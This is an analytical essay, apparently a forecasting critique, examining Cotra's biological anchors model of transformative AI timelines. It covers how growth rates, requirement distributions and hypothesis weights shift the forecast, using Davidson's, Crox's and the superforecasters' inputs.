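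A forecaster in 2020 who gave a one-in-four chance to threefold progress with no limit, and kept everything else the same, would have put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at about 16%. The fast case gives 32%, and Cotra's rates give 11%. Cotra's median would have moved too, but the early tail, which Open Philanthropy cared about most, would have changed the most in proportion.

Alexander notes that Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and gave readers a spreadsheet to adjust, but her model still put less than 10% probability on dates as early as the ones he now considers typical. He thinks a formal analysis with probability distributions for the growth rates might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input.

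### How fast effective compute grew

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, which adds to Cotra's the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, measures progress in effective compute. Because physical compute and algorithmic gains multiply, their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude per year. If g is that total, C the effective compute of the largest run today and R the requirement, then

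years until the requirement is affordable = (log R − log C) / g

In Cotra's model, g changes over time and differs between hypotheses, but Alexander is right that the core of the calculation is dividing R by g. An error in R therefore adds or subtracts a fixed number of years for each order of magnitude, while an error in g lengthens or shortens the entire wait proportionally.

Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while it actually grew about 10.7-fold. He takes the figures from John Crox, who checked Davidson's model against Epoch AI's data in 2025. Epoch AI's 10.7 is the product of 3.6-fold yearly growth in physical compute and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. Cotra and Davidson were close on budgets and the price of computation, but they left out the growing length of training runs, and Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress,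 about 30% a year, was far too low.

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They rebuilt six open-source image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. They found a similar trend in software for linear programming, a kind of mathematical optimisation, where solving times on fixed hardware halved every 13 months over 21 years. Cotra assumed slower rates, partly because she worried that narrow benchmarks overstate progress and partly because a transformative model might need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and language.

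Alexander argues that the error arose because the speed of algorithmic progress depends on how hard the task is. Later research found that this speed can vary tenfold. Matching a 2012 image classifier is an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the easy ways to do it with less compute, while much room for improvement remained at the frontier. If that is right, Cotra's argument about narrow benchmarks led her to adjust the rate in the wrong direction.

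Developers' progress up to 2025 fits this diagnosis quite well. Cotra's inputs give a largest run of 4e26 FLOP in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 that year was about 5e26. Her forecast of physical compute was close, partly because two errors cancelled out. A dollar bought nearly ten times as many FLOP as she had assumed, and developers spent much less than she expected. In 2023 Hadshar noted that Cotra's $1 billion forecast was more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run by then.

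Her figures for algorithmic progress were too low. They imply a gain of 2.7 to 5.7 times from 2020 to 2025, depending on the hypothesis, whereas threefold yearly progress gives 243 times. The largest training runs therefore had 40 to 90 times as much effective compute as she had expected, a gap equal to four to six years of growth at the rates she forecast for the 2030s. Bringing the date all the way forward to about 2030 also requires assuming that the faster rates continue.

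The next table does the division for a requirement of 1e35 FLOP, roughly Cotra's median, starting from 1e23 in 2020.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to cross 12 orders | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 12 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | 1.08 | 11 | 2031 |

Alexander's figure of 3.6 gives a date about ten years earlier than the one Cotra published, so it can't be the average rate in her model. Crox put Davidson's original rate at about 2.5 and the corrected rate at about 12, and 2.5 fits Cotra's date much better. The 3.6 is also suspicious because it matches Epoch AI's figure for physical compute alone. The correction is large with either pair of numbers, and larger than Alexander claims if Crox's are right.

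Alexander gives two arguments for his claim that the medium-horizon anchor alone would give nearly the same date. He says that the low and high anchors cancel out, and that the differences between the horizons hardly matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

Cotra's short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of the twelve, so the point about distance is weaker than it sounds. The disagreement looks small to Alexander mainly because compute has been growing so fast. Crossing those seven orders of magnitude takes developers almost 18 years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but about seven years if it grows 10.7-fold. Someone who accepts the faster rate has a good reason to worry less about the weights, as long as the rate holds.

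Alexander also thinks that tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete, have ruled out the short-horizon anchor. When he wrote, models could do most tasks that take people seconds and were working their way through tasks that take hours. But METR tests trained models, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in one training example. A model trained mostly on short examples may still complete long tasks, perhaps by chaining short steps together, as Cotra herself suggested. METR's results show that such a model would have to do more than answer quickly, but not how much computation it takes to train one.

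### What Crox changed

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox changed both the growth rates and the effective compute needed to automate the whole economy, which he reduced from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. He reported the effect of each change separately.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
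|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement moves the date by eight years and the faster growth moves it by five or six. Crox then built central, aggressive and conservative scenarios, with dates of 2027–28, 2026 and 2035, and gave 2030 as the mean. So the episode Alexander presents as a failure of growth rates is at least as much a disagreement about how much computation is enough, which is what the weights are used to estimate.

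To get the new requirement, Crox first estimated that the best models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research, with a range of 1% to 10%. He put their effective compute at about 1e27 FLOP. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six more orders of magnitude of effective compute. Starting from 2.5% on that scale, full automation would take about 2e32 FLOP. Adjusting for two years of algorithmic progress at threefold per year raises this to roughly 2e33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, close to the median of Cotra's genome hypothesis.

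Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% estimate isn't well supported. He pointed to a METR benchmark on which the leading models of late 2024 scored as well as human researchers who had worked for about four hours. But the result doesn't depend much on that percentage, since starting from 1% raises the requirement only to 5e32. It depends far more on the size of Davidson's gap, which is six orders of magnitude. When Crox widened the gap to eight and assumed 1% automation, the requirement rose to 1e35, most of the way back to his original figure.

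His growth rates have weaknesses too. Researchers can't easily separate better algorithms from better training data, and the threefold figure combines results from different kinds of model and test. Some improvements don't carry over from one family of models to the next, which would make the true rate slower. But the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, beats older designs only at large scale, so small-scale comparisons can understate the gain. Epoch AI had earlier estimated, in December 2022, that the compute requirement halved every nine months, or about 2.5-fold progress a year.

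Crox thinks physical compute can keep growing fourfold or fivefold a year only until about 2030, because after that each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the data centres to train its next model, and about as much again to serve it to customers. In his central scenario, growth in physical compute slows to 2.5-fold a year by about then.

A slowdown in compute growth would make the weights important again. Suppose, as an extreme case, that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2030 and then by only 36% a year, the rate at which physical compute grows in Cotra's model after spending reaches the cap. Developers would reach the short-horizon median around 2028, before the slowdown starts. They would reach the medium-horizon median in 2039 instead of 2031, and the long-horizon median in 2065 instead of 2035. The gap between the short- and long-horizon medians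 would therefore grow from about seven years to about 37.

### The tournament's inputs in Cotra's model

Crox changed the requirement and the growth rates together. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute had already isolated the effect of the growth rates, though not by design. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the questions covered the price of computation, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of image classifiers. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model without changing its hypotheses, weights or requirement distribution, so all the change in the dates came from the shared trends.

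| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 in 2025 (her 2022 figure) | 7e17 in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Training requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Cotra about everything except algorithms. With their inputs, her median date moves from 2050 to about 2090.

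| Forecast | Cotra's inputs | Median superforecaster inputs | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

For the aggressive and conservative columns, Hadshar used the superforecasters' upper and lower estimates for each input, and she treats the two columns as a 90% confidence interval around the median. The superforecasters' spending forecasts caused the largest part of the delay, followed by their price forecasts. Cotra's median barely moved when she tried different weights on the hypotheses. Judging by this rerun, a plausible disagreement about spending and price trends can move the median by 40 years.

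The superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress did almost nothing to offset this, probably because Cotra limits how far that progress can go. At a halving every 1.6 years, the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses reach their limit of two orders of magnitude by about 2031, after which a faster rate makes no difference. Hadshar also tried slowing the superforecasters' rate, since progress may be harder on a general task than on a benchmark, and the results hardly changed. The approximate mixture from earlier, with the superforecasters' inputs and Cotra's limits, gives 21% by 2050, close to Hadshar's 20%.

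The 2090 date deserves little trust because the inputs behind it have proved inaccurate. Doubling $35 million every 8.4 years gives about $300 million for the largest training run in 2050. At the superforecasters' prices, that buys around 1.7e28 FLOP, only about 35 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in 2025. By 2023, one training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, and a dollar already bought more computation than the top of their 90% range. Cotra had forecast spending two years before they did.

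The superforecasters' written arguments help explain the mistake. Some thought the cost of the largest runs had been stuck near $10 million for several years, and others expected a shortage of training text or tighter budgets at companies such as Meta and Google. On the price of computation, Hadshar quotes one team as admitting that five of its eight forecasters had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, and so predicted future prices higher than current ones. The tournament's questions also differed slightly from Cotra's. They asked for a chip's retail price, but large companies pay two to three times less. Hadshar calculated the doubling times from forecasts for only two years, so a low guess for 2050 produces a slow trend for the whole century.

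A rerun of this kind also can't fully show what the superforecasters themselves believed. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer was 3.75% when the institute asked them directly. They gave 13% for artificial general intelligence by the same year, under a definition that didn't require such fast economic growth, so the wording explains only part of the gap. Most of it must come from what Hadshar left unchanged. The superforecasters evidently put the computation requirement much higher than Cotra did, or thought that cheap enough computation wouldn't be sufficient.

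Kokotajlo made the opposite complaint about the exercise, arguing that the requirement distribution is by far the most important input and the most subjective one. He said that replacing it with one he found reasonable, while keeping Cotra's other numbers, moves the median to about 2030. Hadshar agreed that the requirement matters more to the final answer, but replied that the trends still matter to people who accept Cotra's distribution, who would have to move their median from about 2050 to about 2090 if they also accepted the tournament's inputs.

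They are both right, because the effect of a growth rate depends on how far compute still has to grow. If the requirement is two orders of magnitude away, growing 2.5-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold adds about three years. If it is twelve orders of magnitude away, as Cotra's median was in 2020, the slower rate adds 18 years. Kokotajlo puts most of his probability on requirements that developers could reach soon, so even the tournament's slow trends leave some probability on early dates. For someone with Cotra's distribution, the same trends delay the forecast by 40 years.

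## How far each input can move the forecast

Much of the dispute about Cotra's model is over how much a given input could change the forecast, and arithmetic can settle a good part of it. An error inside one hypothesis, however large, can change the forecast probability by at most that hypothesis's weight. The effect of changing the weights is also limited. But prices, budgets and the brain's computing speed affect several hypotheses at once, and the only limit on their effect is too high to be useful.

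### Errors inside one hypothesis

The model's probability for a given year is a weighted sum of the chances that the largest affordable training run would be enough under each hypothesis. Suppose a researcher corrects a private input, meaning a number that only one hypothesis uses, such as the length of evolutionary history. The correction changes that hypothesis's chance from F to a new value F* and leaves the other terms alone. If w is the weight, the total changes by

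P* − P = w × (F* − F)

Correcting a hypothesis with weight w can move the forecast for any date by at most w, because the probability under that hypothesis lies between 0 and 1 both before and after the correction. Corrections to the evolution hypothesis, which has a weight of 10%, can therefore move the forecast by at most 10 percentage points, and corrections to the lifetime hypothesis, which has a weight of 5%, by at most 5.

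The actual room is smaller, because every hypothesis already contributes something. The table uses the approximate chances for 2050 from the previous section.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance that the largest run of 2050 is enough | Most a correction could add (points) | Most it could remove (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 95% | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 78% | 4.4 | 15.6 |
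| Genome | 10% | 67% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 58% | 12.6 | 17.4 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 34% | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| Evolution | 10% | 15% | 8.5 | 1.5 |

If evolution used a billion times more computation than Cotra estimated, the 2050 forecast would fall by at most 1.5 percentage points. Changes to the medium-horizon hypothesis could raise or lower the forecast by much more, although critics have paid far more attention to evolution and the human lifetime.

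The limit applies to probability, and the same change in probability can shift the forecast date by more or fewer years depending on where it falls on the curve. The model's curve rises from 8% in 2030 to 46% in 2050, or about 1.9 points a year, and then by about 0.6 points a year until 2100. A five-point change therefore shifts the date by less than three years before 2050 and by about eight years after it.

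Cotra gives each hypothesis its own rate of algorithmic progress, so a forecaster can revise the rate for one hypothesis without affecting the others. But new evidence can change all six rates together, as research since 2020 has done.

### Changing the weights

The limit for weights follows from the requirement that they add up to 100%, including the share for "none of these". If some hypotheses gain weight, others must lose the same amount, T. T is half the sum of the absolute changes, because that sum counts each transferred point twice, once as a gain and once as a loss.

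The extra weight on the gainers adds between 0 and T to the forecast, depending on how likely those hypotheses make it that the computation is enough. The weight taken from the losers removes between 0 and T. The total change therefore lies between −T and +T. An exact version is also possible:

P* − P = T × (average chance among the gainers − average chance among the losers)

When the weights change, each hypothesis contributes to the change in the forecast in proportion to the weight it gained or lost. Moving weight between two hypotheses doesn't change the forecast for a date if both give it the same probability.

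This limit allows some very large changes. Take a sceptic who adopts two low values that Cotra considers defensible, 75% for evolution or something cheaper and one-third for long horizons or something cheaper:

| | Cotra | Sceptic | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon or cheaper | 80% | 33.3% | −46.7 |
| Evolution | 10% | 41.7% | +31.7 |
| None of these | 10% | 25% | +15 |

T is about 47 points, so the sceptic's forecast for any date could differ from Cotra's by up to that much.

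The actual difference is about half as large. If the sceptic reduces the weights on the five lower-compute hypotheses proportionally, the approximate forecast for 2050 falls 24 percentage points, from 51% to 27%. The change is smaller than the limit because the lower-compute hypotheses don't guarantee success by 2050 and the evolution hypothesis doesn't rule it out.

The gap is similar at the end of the century. Cotra assumes that the price of computation will fall by a factor of at most about two million by 2100. With that limit and the share for "none of these" held at 10%, the same curves give 73% by 2100, while the sceptic gets 48%. The 73% is close to the figure of about 70% that Cotra got when she held the share fixed for Filan. Letting the share shrink to 3%, as her model does, gives 79%, compared with her 78%.

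### Inputs that several hypotheses share

A change in the price of computation alters every F at the same time. The same argument then limits the forecast's movement to the combined weight of all six hypotheses, which is 90 points in 2020 and 97 by 2100, so it rules out very little.

Forecasters' actual disagreements span much of that range. In Hadshar's reruns, the most conservative superforecaster inputs gave 7% by 2050, while the most aggressive inputs from the tournament's experts gave about 51%. Those expert inputs were the only ones from the tournament that produced higher probabilities than Cotra's. The two results are 44 percentage points apart, nearly twice the actual difference between Cotra and the sceptic.

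That range includes some poor forecasts. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, which compares the tournament's inputs with Cotra's, puts little weight on the tournament's later price forecasts because those for 2024 and 2030 looked so wrong. It uses the tournament's shortest price-halving time, which is close to Cotra's. The halving time still matters a great deal, because if prices halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5, a dollar buys about 1.2 orders of magnitude less computation by 2050.

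### Where the spread comes from

A simplified version of the mixture shows how the weights affect the whole distribution. It leaves out "none of these" and scales up the other weights so they add up to 100%. Each hypothesis is a bell curve over the exponents, centred on Cotra's median for that hypothesis, with a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude.

Earlier sections used a standard deviation of four, which fits her published distributions better. The narrower curves overlap less, so the choice between hypotheses matters more, and a test that uses them favors the view that the weights are important.

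The variance of a mixture is the average variance within the hypotheses plus the weighted variance between their centres. Here the first is 2.5 squared, or 6.25, and the second is about 11.9. The total is about 18.2, equivalent to a standard deviation of 4.3 orders of magnitude. About two-thirds of the variance comes from not knowing which hypothesis is right.

| Hypothesis | Centre (exponent) | Rescaled weight | Share of the variance between centres |
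|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 28 | 6% | 20% |
| Short horizon | 31 | 22% | 23% |
| Genome | 33.5 | 11% | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 34.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Long horizon | 38 | 17% | 17% |
| Evolution | 41 | 11% | 39% |

The evolution hypothesis has a ninth of the weight but accounts for two-fifths of the variance between centres, because its centre is far from the mean and variance depends on the square of that distance. The medium-horizon hypothesis contributes almost nothing despite having a third of the weight, because its centre is almost exactly at the mean of 34.5.

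If each hypothesis has a standard deviation of four, the variance within hypotheses is 16 and the variance between them is still 11.9, so the share of total variance due to the choice of hypothesis falls to 43%. Better estimates within each hypothesis would then narrow the distribution more than better weights would.

### Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor

The simplified mixture can also test Astral Codex Ten's claim that the medium-horizon anchor alone would give almost the same forecast.

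| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six hypotheses | 29.2 | 34.4 | 40.3 |
| Medium horizon only | 31.3 | 34.5 | 37.7 |

The claim is right about the median, which moves by only a tenth of an order of magnitude. But the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile shrinks from about 11 orders of magnitude to about six.

The full mixture and the medium-horizon anchor alone differ most in the tails. The mixture gives a 14% chance that 1e30 FLOP would be enough with 2020 algorithms, while the anchor alone gives 4%. The chance that more than 1e40 FLOP is needed is 11% under the mixture and about 1% under the anchor alone. Astral Codex Ten's complaint that the 2020 model gave too little probability to early dates would therefore apply even more strongly to a model with only the medium-horizon anchor.

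The median is stable because changes on one side of it can cancel out changes on the other. Two ways of changing Cotra's rescaled weights happen to move the same amount of weight, about 22 percentage points. One weights the six hypotheses equally, which she tried herself. The other is an invented set that strongly favours low-compute hypotheses, with 10% on lifetime, 40% on short horizons, 10% on genome, 25% on medium horizons, 10% on long horizons and 5% on evolution.

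| Weights | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, rescaled | 29.2 | 34.4 |
| Equal | 27.9 | 34.1 |
| Invented, favouring cheap hypotheses | 28.0 | 32.7 |

Equal weights move the median by only about 0.2 orders of magnitude, because they take weight from near the middle and add it on both sides. The invented weights move the median by 1.6, because they shift almost all the weight towards lower requirements. At the 10th percentile the two sets are nearly the same, and both are more than an order of magnitude below Cotra's figure. This agrees with her own test of equal weights.

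Forecasters can also use the weights to adjust the width on purpose. Hobbhahn does this in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. Besides his best guess and his aggressive version, he gives a personal estimate with more probability on late dates, to allow for pandemics, wars, disruptions of the global economy and unknown unknowns, none of which the model includes. He tells readers to mostly ignore the weights in that version and look only at the final distribution. This is a reasonable way to get a wider curve from a model with too few inputs, but those weights no longer measure how likely each hypothesis is. Anyone who copied them into a model that already included wars and recessions would count those delays twice.

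### From orders of magnitude to years

Dividing a change in the requirement by the yearly growth in effective compute, both in orders of magnitude, gives the shift in years. The previous section's two main growth rates, 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year, are 0.56 and 1.03 orders of magnitude a year.

A third, slower rate of about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year is useful for the period after budgets reach their cap. This is the combined rate if spending grows only as fast as GDP (0.01), prices halve every 2.5 years (0.12) and algorithms halve the requirement every three years (0.10).

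The starting point also matters a little. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra put AlphaStar's training run at about 1.3e23 FLOP and guessed that the largest unpublished run was already two to eight times that size. A start of 3e23 FLOP in 2020 is near the bottom of that range. Starting from 1e24 would bring every date forward by about a year at the 3.6-fold rate and half a year at the 10.7-fold rate.

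| | 10% | Median | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six hypotheses, 3.6-fold growth | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
| Medium horizon only, 3.6-fold growth | 2034 | 2040 | 2046 |
| All six hypotheses, 10.7-fold growth | 2025 | 2031 | 2036 |
| Medium horizon only, 10.7-fold growth | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 |

These medians are a year or two earlier than those in the previous section because the starting point is higher and excluding "none of these" slightly lowers the median requirement.

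Using one anchor instead of six changes each median by less than a year. Changing the growth rate moves the median by nine years, the 10% date by about five and the 90% date by 14.

The effect is just as large at a fixed date. By 2035, the same mixture gives 27% at the slower rate and 84% at the faster one. That 57-point difference exceeds the sceptic's theoretical limit of 47 points. At the slower rate, the invented weights raise the 2035 figure only from 27% to 41%.

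In the faster case, the 10% date has already passed without transformative AI arriving. Growth of 10.7 times a year from 2020 implies about 3e30 FLOP in 2020 terms by October 2026. Removing the probability up to that amount cuts about 17% of the mixture and delays the median date by less than a year. This is a strict version of Cotra's low-end cut, since it allows no time for companies to turn a large enough run into a finished system.

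The next table converts several changes to the requirement into years.

| Change | Shift in the median requirement (orders of magnitude) | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth | Years at the slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution needs a million times more | less than 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep only the medium-horizon anchor | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Medium horizon needs ten times more | +0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
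| Invented weights | −1.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 7 |
| Brain performs ten times more FLOP per second | +1.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 7 |

The last row is a shared input that raises the requirement about 60-fold for the neural network hypotheses and about tenfold for the genome and lifetime hypotheses. The calculation does not change the requirement for the evolution hypothesis, because Cotra's estimate for it is based on nematodes.

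A tenfold error in the brain estimate therefore has the same effect on the median as the large reweighting. Carlsmith's range for the brain extends two orders of magnitude on either side of his central figure. Those extremes would move the median up or down by a little over three orders of magnitude, which is about six years at the 3.6-fold rate and three at the 10.7-fold rate.

The slow rate assumes that algorithms keep improving indefinitely. Under Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress, most of the hypotheses allow no further improvement by 2050, and growth falls to about 0.13 orders of magnitude a year. The invented weights would then move the forecast by about 12 years instead of seven. The weights therefore matter most in forecasts where transformative AI is still far away when spending reaches its cap.

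At 3.6-fold annual growth, new weights would have to lower the median compute requirement by about five orders of magnitude to match the nine-year effect of the faster growth rate. They would need to put about 54% on the lifetime hypothesis, 46% on the short-horizon hypothesis, and nothing on the other four. Cotra gives the lifetime hypothesis 5%.

A change of that size is easier to get in the other direction. With "none of these" included, Cotra's median requirement in this example is about 1e35 FLOP, and the sceptic's is about 3e40. That difference of 5.6 orders of magnitude delays the median by ten years at 3.6-fold growth, from 2041 to 2051, and by about five years at 10.7-fold growth. At the slow rate, the delay would be 24 years. So the common claim that the weights don't affect the median holds for weights that remain roughly balanced around the middle, but not for the sceptic's, which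 nearly all move the same way, even though Cotra finds each of the two probabilities behind them defensible.

### Cotra's aggressive and conservative settings

Cotra published two alternatives to her best guess, the most aggressive and the most conservative she considered plausible. The table's figures come from *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* (2022), which critiques Karnofsky's summary and quotes Cotra's report.

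| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median date | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Cotra considered any probability from 2% to 45% by 2036 potentially defensible. For 2100, she could see herself arriving at anywhere from 60% to 90%, but she was less sure of that range. In the comments on the critique, a forecaster warned against reading the two settings as the ends of a confidence interval, because Cotra never defined them that way. The forecaster had rerun a version of the model with a proper interval for each variable but hadn't published it, and thought this should be the next step.

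Both settings change the weights and the growth inputs together, so their medians can't show which matters more. For instance, the conservative setting puts the largest training run of 2025 at $300 million instead of $1 billion, according to Hadshar.

The conservative median is 40 years later than the best guess and the aggressive one only ten years earlier, which makes the conservative setting look far more extreme. Most of that lopsidedness comes from the growth path. With the best-guess inputs, the largest affordable run grows by about two orders of magnitude between 2040 and 2050. In the 40 years from 2050 to 2090, with budgets tied to GDP and prices close to their limit, it grows by only about three. Measured in computation, the two settings may be almost equally far from the best guess. (This is only a rough comparison, since each setting also changes the growth path.)

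The aggressive figure for 2036 is hard to reach by changing the weights alone. It is 27 points above the best guess, so the limit implies that at least 27 points of weight would have to move, and the exact formula requires more. On the earlier approximation, which runs a few points high for this date, the largest run of 2036 would have a 46% chance of being enough under the short-horizon hypothesis and 74% under the lifetime hypothesis. Moving all 35 points of weight from long horizons, evolution and "none of these" to short horizons would add only about 15 points to the forecast. Moving them all to the lifetime hypothesis would raise its weight to 40% and add about 25 points to the forecast, still short of the 27 needed.

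Hadshar's rerun, which used the superforecasters' median growth inputs and left the weights unchanged, gave the same median date and the same chance by 2100 as Cotra's conservative setting.

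## Separate hypotheses or one wide distribution

Cotra lists six hypotheses in her 2020 report. Epoch AI's guide counts four anchors, one of which, the neural network anchor, has three versions, while Astral Codex Ten says she picked five. How she divided the hypotheses affects both the limits worked out above and the finding that about two-thirds of the spread comes from not knowing which hypothesis is right.

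### Three slices of one parameter

The short-, medium- and long-horizon hypotheses use the same formula, F × H × K × P^α, with the same distributions for F, K, P and α. They differ only in H, the effective horizon length. Cotra divided the span of H into three equal ranges "somewhat arbitrarily" and spread the probability within each range evenly on a log scale. Her weights of 20%, 30% and 15% are therefore the probabilities that H falls in each range, and together they form one coarse prior over H. The weights add up to 65%, so if the formula is right, the probabilities are 31%, 46% and 23%, and the median horizon is about five hours.

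Epoch AI notes that these three anchors don't correspond to any biological process. It suggests that a more accurate way to describe them is to ask how much computation it would take to train a model as good as the human brain. That is one question, and H is an unknown in the answer. (Cotra does treat the three differently when she forecasts algorithmic progress, but that affects later years and not the 2020 requirement.)

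A forecaster with no opinion about horizons might want a flat prior instead, but a prior can be flat on different scales. Giving each order of magnitude an equal chance puts a third of the weight on each of the short, medium and long ranges. The prior could also be flat in q, the fraction of the training data that goes to the shortest-horizon skills in Cotra's toy model of mixed skills. Working backwards from that model gives a short effective horizon when q is above about 0.80, a long one when q is below about 0.54, and a medium one in between. The table shows the approximate 2050 forecast under each prior, with the other hypotheses unchanged.

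| Prior over horizon length | Short | Medium | Long | Transformative AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's weights, rescaled | 31% | 46% | 23% | 51% |
| Equal chance for each order of magnitude | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Equal chance for each value of q | 20% | 26% | 54% | 45% |

Each flat prior favours different horizons, so neither is neutral. But the choice between them changes the forecast by only six points, so her use of three coarse bars does little harm.

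Treating H as a parameter also makes one of Cotra's caveats easier to handle. She expected researchers to need time to build the tools that shorten horizons, so she considered horizons of a few minutes more plausible by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would raise the probability of short horizons over time. A model with three hypotheses would need new weights every year to do this, while a model with one parameter needs only another growth rate. If the horizon fell tenfold per decade (an assumed figure), that would add 0.1 orders of magnitude a year to effective compute, nearly as much as the fall in prices she forecast.

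Naming slices of a distribution can also lead readers to treat them as single points. Astral Codex Ten reports a guess by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, that AI would need to handle tasks lasting between a few weeks and a few months before it could start to improve itself in earnest. Astral Codex Ten concludes that, if so, the seconds, hours and years anchors were all off by at least an order of magnitude. But Cotra's ranges have no gaps between them, and both a few weeks (about two million seconds) and a few months (about ten million) lie inside her long-horizon range, which begins at one million. Task length and effective horizon are different quantities, but even if they were the same, the guess would fall within her hypotheses.

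### What the other hypotheses share

The genome hypothesis uses the same F, K and α as the neural network hypotheses. Its horizons run from 1 to 32 years, the upper half of the long-horizon range on a logarithmic scale. The number of parameters sets it apart. Together, the genome and neural network hypotheses hold 75% of the weight, and all of them depend directly on Cotra's brain-based estimate that a transformative model performs about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.

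The lifetime hypothesis doesn't use that figure, but it also starts from the brain's FLOP per second, so changing the brain estimate shifts hypotheses that carry 80% of the weight. The evolution curve isn't fully independent either, because Cotra widened it using the same distribution for how much better or worse human designs are than brains.

If the brain performs ten times as many FLOP per second as she estimated, the approximate forecast for 2050 falls from 51% to about 40%, because five of the six curves shift together towards higher compute requirements.

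The genome hypothesis overlaps even more with the others under the interpretation that accounts for nearly all its weight. In that interpretation, genome size only sets how many data points need a long horizon. With her central values, 7.5e8 parameters need about 2e10 data points of around five years each, while the ordinary network needs 6.5e14 data points in total. If the remaining data points last one second each, the average horizon is a little over an hour and a half, a medium horizon. Most of the genome hypothesis's 10% therefore adds to the probability already on medium horizons.

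The lifetime and evolution hypotheses conflict on how efficiently machines learn. Under the lifetime hypothesis, existing methods learn about as efficiently as a person. Under the evolution hypothesis, they are only about as efficient as natural selection, so human designers have barely reduced the computation needed to find a good learner, compared with starting from a randomly connected network of a few dozen neurons. Strong evidence for either hypothesis would count against the other.

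Changing the horizon within Cotra's range is not enough to make the neural network formula match the lifetime hypothesis. Even with a one-second horizon, her central values give 6.5e30 FLOP, about 6,500 times the lifetime median of 1e27 FLOP before the low-end cut.

The boundary with the evolution hypothesis is less clear. Cotra points out that developers could use as much computation as evolution did by training a model of 1e18 FLOP per subjective second on the amount of data that existing trends predict. This is the neural network formula with a larger F. With her usual ratio of computation to parameters, a horizon of about six weeks gives a total of 1e41 FLOP. She classifies successful runs by size, not method, so this run would count as a success for the evolution hypothesis.

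### Drawing the lines elsewhere

A modeller can regroup these hypotheses without changing the forecast. The next table shows this for the simplified mixture from the previous section. Every row has the same total distribution and variance.

| Division | Number of hypotheses | Share of the variance due to the choice of hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Each horizon range cut into three again | 12 | 68% |
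| Cotra's | 6 | 66% |
| One neural network hypothesis | 4 | 40% |
| Neural network and genome combined | 3 | 39% |
| Everything combined | 1 | 0% |

The limits on how far an input can move the forecast change in the same way. Suppose a critic is sure that horizons are short. In Cotra's version, the critic moves 45 points of weight to the short-horizon hypothesis, and the approximate 2050 forecast rises from 51% to 64%. In a version with one neural network hypothesis, which has 65% of the weight, the critic leaves the weights alone and corrects that hypothesis's private input, H, and the forecast again rises to 64%. A critic who is sure that horizons are long gets 35% in both versions.

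Cotra could also have divided the model by the speed of the brain, with separate hypotheses for slow, medium and fast brains. Disagreements about how many FLOP a synapse performs would then be about the weights, while those about horizons would be about the parameters. So whether the weights matter more than the parameters depends partly on how the modeller divides the hypotheses.

The dispute between Kokotajlo and Hadshar doesn't have this problem, because the training requirement and the growth trends are different quantities however anyone groups the anchors. (Moving the base year does shift some algorithmic progress from one to the other.)

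### The case for one curve and the case for names

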